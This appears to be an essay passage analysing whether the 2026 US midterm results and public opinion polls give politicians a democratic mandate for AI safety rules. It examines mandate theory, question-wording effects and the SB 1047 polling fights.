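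That remark can support either side. If voters had no particular measure in mind, they gave no instruction about audits or shutdown rules. But a wish for more control over technology might reasonably include control over the most powerful AI systems, and someone who insists that voters were thinking only of their power bills is also speaking for them. Under the wider reading, though, supporters of nearly any technology bill could claim that it answers this wish, including supporters of bills that contradict each other.

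Jennifer Huddleston and Christopher Gardner (2026) make a different objection in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They note that 21 of the measures that passed were in Ohio and that the restrictions varied. They argue that such decisions belong to local communities and that Senator Bernie Sanders is wrong to infer support for a national ban from them. Cato opposes most regulation, so its conclusion is unsurprising, but the argument is sound for data centres. A town that rejects a data centre next to its school hasn't expressed a view on data centres elsewhere. The argument applies less to frontier models, since no town can decide whether a model that anyone can use online should be tested first.

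Technology industry insiders were convinced that the midterm results weren't a repudiation of large technology companies or data centres, according to Landymore (2026), in *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them*. The industry's explanation was that the backlash was "anti-Trump" and not "anti-tech", according to an Ars Technica headline that LampLighter (2026), in *Big Tech*, reposted on the news-sharing site Drudge Retort.

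The industry's explanation has some support. Midterm voters often punish the president's party, and Miller and colleagues mention strong national headwinds against Republicans, who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. But the explanation is also a claim about motives, which ballots don't record. It is especially weak for the local measures, which didn't have Trump's name on them. A verdict on the president would have divided the parties, but Mills reports that Nathaniel Persily, the Stanford law professor, said Democrats and Republicans voted much the same way in the areas that restricted data centres.

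The funding groups also interpreted the results in their own favor. Public First, which wants stricter rules, saw 10 of its 17 candidates win, and its co-founder Brad Carson called the outcome a crushing blow to the industry's efforts against regulation. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, saw 41 of its 48 win and claimed successes too. NDTV Profit notes that Leading the Future gave money to plenty of candidates in safe seats, many with little record on AI. Its higher success rate is therefore largely a result of how it picked candidates and is almost no evidence of what voters think of AI.

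### Whether any law could meet the standard

The obvious reply is that hardly any law has had such a mandate. The 1988 Los Angeles Times article *Many Elections Turned on Symbols and Emotions, Not Specific Policies* concluded that few presidents had taken office with a clear mandate, and in it Truman biographer Robert Ferrell called presidential mandates "usually pretty tenuous." Kelley rejected Johnson's specific claims about the 1964 election, yet in 1965 Congress passed Medicare and the Voting Rights Act. Few people now think those laws lacked authority because too few voters had named them as a reason to like Johnson.

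This reply succeeds against anyone who thinks Congress needs a mandate to pass an AI law. Dahl doesn't think that. He says an election gives presidents and members of Congress the legitimate authority to try, by constitutional means, to get their policies adopted. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, takes a similar view of the 2026 vote. He writes that AI seems to have decided people's votes only in some local contests, but that the election will still determine what happens to AI.

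The reply doesn't help Trahan or Haven, who said that voters had asked for their policies. If almost no law has had a mandate, their policies probably don't have one either. Dahl also thinks false claims of a mandate do harm, because they mislead citizens and make the aims of particular groups look like the national interest. This would apply to AI safety groups as much as to AI companies.

The reply does show that the standard can be too strict. Saul points out that campaigns influence voters in ways they don't notice, for example through the music in a commercial. If that cancelled a mandate, she says, there would be no democratic mandates at all. Nor can voters be expected to have a law's details in mind, such as SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths.

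A more reasonable standard is whether voters would recognise the law as a response to what they wanted. Many parents who want AI companies to answer for their products would probably recognise a rule that makes companies test models for dangerous abilities, even if the tests covered dangers that hadn't occurred to them. People who voted against a data centre because of their electricity bills would be much less likely to see a permanent ban on superintelligence that way. So the reply works for the milder measures, provided that their supporters' demands concerned the conduct of AI companies.

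Even on this looser standard, two elections can produce opposite mandates. In Australia, a conservative coalition won the lower house after promising to sell part of Telstra, the state telephone company. It had no majority in the Senate, where parties that had been just as clear in opposing the sale threatened to block the bill. Polls showed that most voters opposed the sale. Murray Goot, an Australian political scientist, recounts that Cheryl Kernot, who led one of those parties, said the electorate had deliberately provided "two competing mandates".

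The United States is now in a similar position. Trump won in 2024 on a platform that promised to repeal his predecessor's executive order on AI, and he has refused to consider a pause. He also keeps his veto until January 2029. If Democrats in Congress can claim a mandate from 2026, he can claim one from 2024 by the same reasoning. Under the theory that Dahl attacked, the president's policies should prevail in such conflicts, but few of the people who now claim a mandate for AI rules would accept that.

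## The case that support only permits such policy and representatives must justify it

Trump and the Democrats in Congress can each claim a mandate on AI, but people who think public support only permits a policy don't have to decide whose claim is better. On their view, as on Dahl's, both sides have authority because they won office. Polls help these politicians predict what the public will tolerate, but the politicians make the decision, and they must give the public their reasons and answer for the results.

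In *Public opinion versus popular opinion*, Nisbet (1975) called it a heresy to think that a government is legitimate in proportion to its support in the polls. He blamed that belief for official propaganda, since agencies try to shape the opinion they are courting, and for officials who abandon their responsibilities when they meet some real or imagined expression of opinion. A congressman who says he voted for AI audits because 86% of Americans wanted independent standards has taken a step toward abandoning his responsibility, because he can blame public opinion if the audits turn out to be useless.

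Unlike the other two positions, this one also doesn't require anyone to work out what voters had in mind. That is difficult because very few voters have a view on how to test whether a model helps someone grow a virus.

This view has some awkward consequences, though. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports a Politico survey in which 48% favoured pausing the development of more advanced models and 31% favoured continuing. If representatives' authority comes from their office, Congress would have the same authority to enact a pause if those figures were reversed, and Trump would have the same authority to veto it.

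### Opinion that permits and opinion that directs

The distinction comes from the American political scientist V. O. Key, whose *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961) drew on three decades of national surveys. Key defined public opinion as the private opinions that governments "find it prudent to heed." Opinion directs officials when people agree on something and feel strongly enough that officials expect to suffer for ignoring them. In a permissive consensus, most people approve of a policy, or at least wouldn't mind it, but few would notice if the government did nothing. Key thought much consensus rested on apathy and inertia. He compared opinion to a system of dikes, which keeps policy within certain limits and leaves officials to choose a course between them.

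Holsti (1993), in *Toward an Operational Definition of Consensus*, points out that Key didn't say how much agreement makes a consensus. Other researchers had set the threshold anywhere from a bare majority to 90%. Holsti measures agreement within each party separately. Agreement of at least 75% in both parties is a strong bipartisan consensus, 75% in one and at least 50% in the other is moderate, and between 50% and 75% in both is weak.

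Three 2026 polls that report results by party fall at different levels of this scheme: Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), Verasight's *91% of U.S. Voters Want AI Regulated* (2026), and an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey that Gioino cites in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (2026).

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Level of consensus |
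| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulation should put protecting the public ahead of innovation (Fox News) | 83% | 77% | Strong |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | 77% | 53% | Moderate |
| AI needs significant regulation (Verasight) | 65% | 51% | Weak |

The comparison is rough because the pollsters asked different questions of different samples. Holsti's cut-offs are also arbitrary, as he admits. If the share of Republicans who wanted significant regulation had been two points lower, the last row would count as a dissensus under his scheme.

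These figures measure how widely people agree, but Key's distinction also depends on how strongly they feel. Gioino notes that background checks for gun buyers have close to 90% support in both parties, yet Congress rarely acts on guns. A legislator also can't learn from the AI polls which law to write. When Verasight asked who should be responsible for AI safety, 43% chose the companies, 28% the government and 26% an independent third party. "Responsible" could mean writing the rules or preventing the harm, so some of the 43% may want strict laws. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who co-wrote his state's frontier AI law and lost a primary for Congress in 2026, told Gioino that most voters have an "answer key" in their heads on issues like Medicare, but that on AI even the questions are unsettled.

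### How Europe's permissive consensus ended

In 1970 the political scientists Leon Lindberg and Stuart Scheingold applied Key's idea to European integration. France, West Germany and four neighbours had been building common institutions since the 1950s, first for coal and steel and then for trade and farming. Most voters mildly approved or paid no attention, so ministers and officials could bargain over the details without explaining much to the public.

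This worked while the results had little effect on daily life. The Maastricht Treaty, signed in February 1992, provided for a single currency. Danish voters rejected it that June by 50.7% to 49.3%, and French voters approved it in September with only 51%. Denmark accepted the treaty a year later, after obtaining exemptions that included one from the currency. In 2005 French and Dutch voters rejected a proposed European constitution. Governments then moved most of its content into the Lisbon Treaty. Only Ireland held a referendum on that treaty, and its voters rejected it in 2008 and approved it in 2009. By then the political scientists Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks were writing that a "constraining dissensus" had replaced the permissive consensus, meaning that leaders now negotiated knowing that voters might reject the result.

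Someone who thinks permission is enough can point out that the method produced about forty years of policy, most of which survived. A critic can reply that voters voted late, on a large package they could only accept or reject, and that governments then worked around some of the results.

Both points apply to AI. Incident reporting is as remote from most people's lives as coal and steel tariffs were, so permission for it could last a long time. People might withdraw permission for a pause once it kept a popular product off the market. Europeans were mostly content when their leaders began integration, but many Americans are already anxious about AI and expect the government to act. They might withdraw permission because a safety law did nothing for their jobs.

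### What trustees and delegates owe their voters

Edmund Burke gave the classic statement of the trustee model in 1774, when he told the Bristol voters who had just elected him to Parliament that a representative owes them his judgement and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion." He went on to support freer trade with Ireland and relief for Catholics, which many of his constituents disliked. In 1780 he returned to Bristol to defend his record, but he withdrew from the election when he saw that he was going to lose, and his patron soon found him another seat.

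Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), argued that the trustee and delegate models each capture part of what it means to represent people. Representing people means acting in their interests while being responsive to them. A representative must therefore do more than pass on instructions, but she can't go against her constituents all the time. When she does depart from their wishes, she owes them an explanation in terms of their interests.

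Suppose a congresswoman fears an engineered pandemic or a loss of control of AI, while most of her voters worry about jobs. As a delegate, she could vote for independent safety standards because her voters favour them. She would have to devote most of her time to jobs, and she couldn't push for a pause unless her voters wanted one. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans think it is extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. She could take that as an instruction about the goal, but she would still have to choose the means.

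A representative acting as a trustee could make catastrophe her priority and vote for a pause that her voters opposed. Pitkin would allow this if the representative explained herself. Explaining herself is in one way easier for her than it was for Burke, because her voters already back many of the measures and disagree with her mainly about what is urgent. They also have an obvious interest in not dying in a pandemic. But her reasons rest on forecasts that experts dispute, so to be honest she has to include the dispute in her explanation. She also has to give her real motive, which rules out the insincere reasons that worried Quong.

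A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, took a similar view in AAPOR (2013). It thought that leaders are better off knowing where the public stands and can explain their reasons when they act against public opinion.

Americans are inconsistent about whether officials should follow the majority or their own judgement. Brookings describes a 2001 survey in which 68% said the majority's views should have a great deal of influence on officials in Washington. When the pollsters rephrased the question to include an alternative, 42% said officials should use their own knowledge and judgement even if that meant going against the majority.

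### Leicht's case for settling frontier rules quietly

Burke made his case in public, but Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI policy, argues in *Seductive Salience* that politicians should decide some AI questions while few people are paying attention. He criticizes a theory common among campaigners that as AI becomes more salient, politicians will take an interest and then act on public opinion about AI policy.

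Leicht thinks high salience makes policy worse, because voters will notice that AI matters without being able to tell what it is doing. AI's benefits mostly arrive as economic growth, which people don't credit to AI, while local job losses are easy to see. Once AI job losses become a political issue, people will blame AI for unemployment that has other causes. The dangers he takes most seriously, such as misuse in cyberattacks and biology or unpredictable behaviour by advanced models, don't build up in a way the public can follow, and things may go well until they suddenly go wrong.

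Politicians then attach AI to whatever they were already campaigning on. Leicht's examples are Senator Bernie Sanders, whose long fight against corporate power has led him to support a pause, and Senator Josh Hawley, a critic of large technology companies who now criticises AI developers. Their success depends on whether voters accept the link to AI and on how bad voters feel about the economy or the country, neither of which people who work on AI policy can predict or control. Leicht says majorities will then depend more on the consumer price index than on anything AI systems do.

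He thinks some AI issues do need public pressure. Large-scale redistribution to workers who lose their jobs would never pass without it, so he advises people to prepare workable proposals before it arrives. Public anger is also good at blocking policies. Proposals in Congress to bar states from regulating AI failed against a coalition that ranged from Nashville musicians to people who fear human extinction. Its members only had to agree to oppose the proposals, and they now disagree about what the law should do.

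Leicht thinks frontier safety is different because a rule that is roughly right can have the opposite of its intended effect. A heavy-handed rule on releases might lead companies to use their best models internally, where the public has less influence over them. A rule could also target a technical detail that soon stops mattering. So Leicht wants industry and advocates of regulation to settle precise rules early, while compromise is still possible. He suggests both sides use some of their political spending to keep politicians from turning these questions into campaign issues.

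He admits that this means delaying "a certain amount of public say" and that the thought keeps him up at night. He answers that elected representatives in a republic have "some prerogative" to look for a solution during their term, after which the public should deliberate on the record they submit. He would give them at least until the next presidential election, in 2028.

Leicht relies on examples and on reasoning about incentives, and he doesn't compare laws passed quietly with laws passed under public pressure. The examples are good, though, and the point about precision is hard to dismiss. A pause that ends at the wrong moment, or a testing rule that covers the wrong models, may do very little good.

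But Leicht combines two proposals that need separate defences. One is that representatives should use their judgement before the public has made up its mind, which Burke would have accepted. The other is that interest groups should pay to keep an issue out of campaigns. A representative who must justify her decisions to the public can't also hope that the public isn't listening. Low salience doesn't have to mean secrecy, since Congress could hold open hearings on a dull bill and publish its reasons. That would keep most of what he wants but give up some control, because anyone could come to the hearings and start a public fight over the bill.

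The period of little political attention to AI may be over anyway. Riccardi reports in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028* that Tomorrow Together, which had spent $6.5 million on candidates who wanted more regulation, announced a $1.1 million research effort on how to talk to voters about AI. The announcement came at a Democratic conference after the midterms, where the party's data analyst David Shor said he was watching "the birth of a new political issue." Attendees had an interest in believing this. But if both parties plan to campaign on AI in 2028, very few frontier rules will stay out of the campaign.

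### Whether voters could judge the record

Leicht's answer to the democratic worry depends on the public being able to judge the record later. The public can do this for a policy such as road repair, but can't easily do it for a law against catastrophe, because the country looks the same whether the law prevented a disaster or none was coming.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little a voter would learn from a law's results. Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year without an effective law and a 1% chance with one, and a voter thinks the law is equally likely to work or do nothing. The chance of four years without a catastrophe is about 96% if the law works (0.99 to the fourth power) and about 92% if it doesn't (0.98 to the fourth power). After four such years, her confidence that the law works should rise from 50% to 96/(96 + 92), or about 51%. If a catastrophe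 did happen in that time, her confidence should fall only to about 34%, because even a good law sometimes fails.

Voters also seem to give politicians little credit for prevention, even when they can judge it. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, even though preparedness saved far more money. A politician who expects voters to treat AI the same way has little reason to get the details right.

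The election schedule makes this worse. Voters in the 2028 election would have little more than a year of results from a law that Congress passed in the summer of 2027. Trump, whose veto could decide whether there is a law, can't run again. The Los Angeles Times reports that 67% of adults disapprove of his handling of AI, but they can only vote against his party.

Voters could judge the conduct of officials and companies, which is easier to see than prevented disasters. They could check whether companies filed incident reports on time and whether the regulator acted when an auditor found a problem. Some states already require incident reports by law, which creates part of the record voters would need. That record would give them reasonable evidence of negligence, though a diligent regulator might still be enforcing the wrong tests.

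### Voters who want a say

The other objection is that voters have already said they don't want to wait. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), published by the news site Semafor, reports on a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters. Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI development. Half of respondents said AI was moving too fast, but respondents ranked AI last on a list of 13 issues they cared about.

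The poll was for Who Decides, a new nonprofit that Bores launched to give the public a say. Respondents had to compare the public with billionaires, which is an easy choice. Few people would call a vote in Congress rule by billionaires, so someone could agree with the majority and still be happy for Congress to decide. The result is weak evidence against the trustee model. It is stronger evidence against Leicht's plan, under which companies and advocacy groups would negotiate a compromise and use their money to keep it quiet. Sanders, in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, cites a Quinnipiac poll in which only 5% thought that people and organisations representing their interests were leading AI development. A settlement that those companies had helped to write would start with very little trust.

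The political scientist Jack Walker made an older, theoretical version of this objection in *A Critique of the Elitist Theory of Democracy* (1966). He criticised a group of writers, including Key, for reducing democracy to a system in which leaders govern and citizens occasionally choose between them. Walker thought this gave up the earlier hope that people become better citizens by taking part. He also thought theorists were too quick to treat apathy as contentment. Many people who ignore AI policy may do so because they think nobody would listen to them.

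Citizens' assemblies might give the public a say without a national campaign. A March article in Fortune (2026) proposes that a representative group of ordinary people should hear experts, deliberate, and set binding goals for AI, leaving technical experts to carry them out. Its main example is Ireland, where assemblies helped break long deadlocks over same-sex marriage and abortion. But the Irish assemblies only made recommendations, and the country then voted in referendums.

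A citizens' assembly on AI could consider details that a poll can't cover, such as when a pause should end, and could do so before the parties had taken sides. But its roughly one hundred members would be unelected, so Congress would still have to decide whether to follow their advice and explain its decision to the public.

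## How firm the support is when questions, trade-offs and opponents change

All three positions take the poll results roughly at face value. But a majority is of little use to officials, even as permission, if it disappears when a pollster rephrases the question or an opponent advertises against the policy. Few Americans have thought for long about pre-deployment testing, so some of the 86% who told Quinnipiac they wanted independent standards may have formed that view only when asked.

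### Answers from people who have no opinion

*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), by the political scientist Philip Converse, used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Many people switched sides between interviews, apparently at random, but the overall percentages hardly moved because the switches cancelled out. Converse estimated that less than a fifth of the sample had a real and stable opinion on the question.

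In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked local residents whether they favoured repealing the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which does not exist. About a third gave an opinion. Far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had thought about the matter. The Washington Post repeated the experiment in 1995, telling some people that President Clinton wanted to repeal the act and others that Republicans in Congress did. Democrats and Republicans split along party lines.

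Someone who has never heard of an AI audit may still distrust technology companies and like the idea of safety, and can answer a survey question about audits on that basis. Her answer reflects her general attitude, but it might change once she hears what an audit would cost or who opposes it.

Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out. In one experiment, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked one group whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and asked another group whether they agreed with the reverse. About 60% of one group and 57% of the other agreed. Asking people to choose between two statements avoids this problem, but the result then depends on which alternative the pollster offers.

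Many AI polls use opt-in panels, whose members sign up to answer online surveys, usually for small rewards. Pollsters weight the answers so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education, but weighting can't correct for people who click through without reading, and the usual margin of error assumes random selection. In 2024 Pew Research Center discussed an opt-in poll in which 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the question to its own randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. Careless respondents tend to choose positive answers, so an opt-in panel can inflate support for almost any proposal.

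Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to repeating Converse's method on AI. The center interviewed 1,241 members of a randomly recruited panel in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. On a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match, people's two answers scored 0.64 on AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 on data centres near their home. So most people weren't answering at random, but many changed their answers within four months. Some of the movement on data centres was a real change of opinion, since opposition rose from 49% to 61%.

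The center published no such figure for its question on regulation. The share who thought the government had done too little was 65% in the spring and 68% in the summer. Converse's totals were similarly steady, even though many people changed their answers between interviews.

### The AI Policy Institute's survey

Daniel Colson founded the AI Policy Institute to campaign for policies that reduce catastrophic risk from AI, and it runs its own polls. For *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), it surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026, giving less weight to people who failed attention checks. In 2023 it paid YouGov to repeat some of its poll questions, and the results were close. This gives some reassurance about the panel, but YouGov used identical wording, so the comparison couldn't reveal a problem with the questions.

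The central questions made respondents choose between two of three approaches:

- no regulation, with users alone responsible for illegal activity;
- mandatory safety and security standards for the most advanced models, including guardrails against extreme risks;
- a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than existing ones, until research shows that they would be safe.

Respondents chose standards over no regulation by 78% to 8%, and over a ban by 66% to 21%. They chose a ban over no regulation by 63% to 17%.

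Mandatory standards beat each of the other options in a head-to-head vote, which makes them what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner. This is good evidence that support is firm, because nobody could defeat standards by choosing which two of these options to put to a vote. But standards were also the moderate option in both pairings, so a respondent who knew nothing about AI and simply disliked extremes would have chosen them both times.

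The description of the standards gave two examples of extreme risks: people using AI to create bioweapons, and AI evading human control. Anyone who read the question therefore knew that the standards were meant to prevent catastrophes, which matters if a mandate covers only what voters had in mind. The examples also gave respondents a reason to choose standards. The institute says it presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the full wording in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) shows that the question behind the 78% mentioned no cost of standards.

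Other questions in the survey did include an objection. The table shows all eight questions the institute asked about federal oversight, five of which were forced choices.

| What respondents considered | For oversight | Against | Objection in the question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | None |
| A bill requiring companies to run safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | Slower innovation, too much government control |
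| Focusing on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | The need to stay ahead of foreign competitors |
| Formal review like that for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | Red tape, slower innovation |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | None |
| A formal safety review process | 65% | 19% | Red tape, government control over products |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | Companies understand the technology best |
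| Tests by government experts for national security risks | 59% | 23% | Government influence over companies, slower development |

The AI Policy Institute acknowledges that "the size of the oversight majority depends on the question". When questions included an objection, support ranged from 59% to 71%, so a fair estimate for mandatory testing is about two thirds, well below the headline figure. The objections were also mild, since nobody told respondents that testing might delay a product they use or raise its price.

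The institute's highest figures should be discounted the most, because they came from agree-or-disagree statements presented without an opposing argument. It found 86% agreement that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", 84% that Congress should address the risk of losing control, and 82% that companies shouldn't build systems smarter than humans until they can show they can control them. The statement about Congress began by asserting that there is a serious risk of losing control, so people who doubted the risk but wanted Congress to look into it had no accurate answer to give.

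### Why support for a ban rises and falls

The ban, worded the same way both times, got 63% against no regulation but 21% against standards. So most people who chose it over no regulation preferred standards to a ban. A campaigner who asked only the first question could have reported that Americans want a ban by nearly four to one, and one who asked only the second could have reported that they reject it by more than three to one.

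The figure a legislator should use depends on what will happen if the ban fails. If Congress is about to pass testing requirements, the 21% is more relevant. If Congress is deadlocked, the alternative to a ban is the status quo, and the 63% is closer. It still overstates support somewhat, because the "no regulation" option ignores existing laws in California and other states.

The institute asked similar questions in January 2025. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 73% of 1,228 respondents chose mandatory safety measures and 7% chose no regulation. The mandatory option then also required approval from a government board before release, so the rise to 78% may only reflect the later question's milder wording.

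The result for the ban changed more. In January 2025, 48% preferred a ban to no regulation and 18% preferred no regulation, which left about a third unsure. By June 2026, support for the ban had risen 15 points and support for no regulation had fallen only one, so nearly all the gain matched a drop in the unsure share. The two samples differed and the wording may have too, but this pattern would be expected if people who had no opinion in 2025 had since formed one.

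Support for banning local data centres was 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no rules on AI, but 38% when the alternative came with guardrails, which 47% preferred. Those guardrails included worker retraining as well as safety requirements, so the 19-point fall doesn't show how much safety rules alone would reduce support for a ban.

A sponsor can emphasise one reading of an ambiguous result, as happened with a question on state laws. Half of respondents would let states regulate AI until Congress passes a law, 20% would let states set their own rules, and 16% would bar states from doing so. The institute adds the first two groups together and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. An AI company could just as well add the first and last groups and report that 66% think states should stop once Congress has acted. Whether the FRONTIER Act's block on some state rules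 looks popular therefore depends on which total is used.

### Pollsters with other methods and sponsors

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tries to find out what people think after they have heard the arguments. Its staff write a briefing and the strongest arguments for and against a proposal, and experts from both sides check them. Respondents rate each argument before they give their view. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the program's survey of 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025.

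Between 59% and 69% of respondents found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation. Between 77% and 84% found the arguments in favour convincing, so many people must have found both sides convincing. After considering these arguments, 79% wanted AI programs to pass a government test before use, compared with 81% in 2024. Since support stayed high even though most respondents found the opposing arguments convincing, it is unlikely to consist mainly of opinions made up on the spot.

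But the program also used opt-in panels, and the tests it described were for AI that makes decisions in areas like hiring, health care and welfare. They would check for illegal or biased decisions and security flaws. People can easily picture an unfair hiring decision, but they may be less sure about a test for whether a model evades shutdown.

Verasight, which recruits partly by choosing addresses and phone numbers at random, surveyed 1,690 adults in June 2026. In the results, published in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% supported independent review of the most powerful AI systems before deployment, and 80% supported letting the federal government block the release of a risky one. Slightly more than half strongly supported independent review, which suggests that many people care about it.

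But respondents could only choose a degree of support or opposition. When other questions in the same survey let them say they had no opinion or weren't sure, many did. Asked whether they trusted the government or the AI company Anthropic more to judge whether a model is safe, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. About a third said they weren't sure who should have the final say when the two disagree. Many of the 89% therefore seem to want somebody to check but haven't decided who.

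Large majorities have also supported AI safety rules in surveys that mention possible harm to innovation or to America's position against China. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of respondents to a 2025 Gallup survey wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development even if it meant fewer rules. The word "maintain" probably raised support, since it implies that the rules already exist and that the other side wants to remove them. Gallup also didn't say which rules it meant.

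Fox News used a better sample, drawn at random from a national file of registered voters, and most respondents spoke to a live interviewer. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten preferred careful development to manage risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Voters split over who should regulate AI, with 28% choosing the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Since none of the four got even a third, the eight in ten can't be counted as supporters of a bill that gives the job to any one of them.

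*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research in April. A majority preferred stricter rules, even if that meant giving up the lead to China. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, though by a smaller margin than among Democrats. In a 2025 survey by the same firm, most voters also wanted America to keep its lead and to slow China's progress. Voters want both safety and the lead, but most choose safety if they have to pick one.

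These results suggest that the argument about China is a weak way to turn the public against domestic safety rules. Similarly, in the AP-NORC poll in the Los Angeles Times, slightly fewer than half of adults thought competing with China was a highly important aim for AI policy, compared with about eight in ten for human control. The argument works better against international agreements. When the AI Policy Institute mentioned foreign influence and unrestricted Chinese development, support for shared standards with other countries was 55%. In the Fox News poll of May 2026, voters split 51% to 49% on whether to coordinate with other countries at all. A pause that depends on a treaty would therefore start with a much smaller majority than a domestic testing rule.

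### Two polls on a pause, a few days apart

In September 2026 the progressive polling firm Data for Progress found that likely voters backed, by 68% to 25%, a bill from Sanders and Casar to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). Within a week, a poll of 2,064 adults by the research firm Public First for Politico found 48% in favour of a pause and 31% against, a result campaigners have also cited. Another 22% didn't know, according to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026).

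Opinion is unlikely to have turned against a pause in those few days, when several former and current Anthropic employees were warning that AI could kill everyone. Differences between the questions are a better explanation. According to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the Politico poll, people who favoured continuing did so because they expected more powerful models to bring significant benefits to humanity. A respondent who weighs a pause against those benefits has something to lose by choosing it. The result was similar in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, where between 45% and 51% favoured a pause, so it probably did not come from one unusual sample.

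Another weakness of the 68% figure is that Common Dreams published it on 10 September, before the two sponsors unveiled the bill's text on the 23rd. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill includes prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations, which opponents would certainly mention in a campaign. The bill would also end the pause once federal safety rules exist, so some of the 68% may have mainly wanted the rules.

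### What happened to the polls on California's SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047, the 2024 predecessor of SB 53, would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them and made developers liable for catastrophic harm if they hadn't taken precautions. Both sides commissioned polls. The American Prospect reports that a May poll for the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, found 77% support. An August poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which promoted the result just before the legislature's final votes, found 28% support.

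*California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the Chamber's questions. Respondents first read that AI could bring up to 11 million new jobs to the state. The next question described SB 1047 as a law under which small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not implementing "orders from state bureaucrats", and said that it might drive companies and jobs away. The question gave no argument in favour of the bill, and it was misleading because the bill covered only developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model. Even so, only 46% opposed the bill, and 26% were neutral.

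The AI Policy Institute's own polls included arguments from both sides. Its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) found 59% support and 20% opposition in July, and The American Prospect reports 65% support in early August and 70% later that month. Support in these polls rose while technology companies were campaigning against the bill, but the companies were mostly lobbying legislators and the governor, and probably few voters noticed.

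The most informative poll came in September. After criticism of its earlier surveys, the institute wrote the questions jointly with Dean Ball, a researcher who was sceptical of regulating AI. AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the results from 1,018 likely voters at three points in the interview:

- after a description of the bill with a short argument from each side, 62% supported it and 25% opposed it;
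- after fuller arguments, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents;
- after a list of prominent people and groups on each side, 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the opponents.

Within a single interview, the bill's lead shrank from 37 points to 15. The comparison is imperfect because the later questions asked which side people agreed with, and someone can support a bill while finding its critics persuasive. But that difference doesn't easily explain the change among Democrats. After respondents read a list of opponents that included two well-known Democrats, Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, the share of Democrats siding with the bill fell from 61% to 50%. Among Republicans it went from 46% to 47%. Like the people the Washington Post asked about a fictitious law, these voters took guidance from politicians they knew.

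The two sides also got opposite answers on whether California should act. In the Chamber's poll, voters preferred federal to state policy by 51% to 25%. In the joint poll, 47% said California should take the lead if Congress remained inactive, and 34% said only the federal government should regulate AI. Most of the difference seems to come from the joint poll's condition that Congress remained inactive, which was true in 2024.

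Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) argues that misstatements of the bill's contents had influenced its final amendments. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, two weeks after the joint poll, despite a lead of 15 to 37 points for the bill. Few Californians were basing their votes on the issue.

### Gun background checks at the ballot box

No American state has yet held a referendum on testing AI models, so the nearest evidence of how a full campaign affects support for a popular safety rule comes from other issues. In 2016 Maine and Nevada voted on requiring background checks for private gun sales. National polls had long shown 80% to 90% support for these checks. The measure failed in Maine with 48% of the vote and passed in Nevada with just over 50%, by fewer than 10,000 votes out of more than a million. Supporters had more money than opponents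 in both states.

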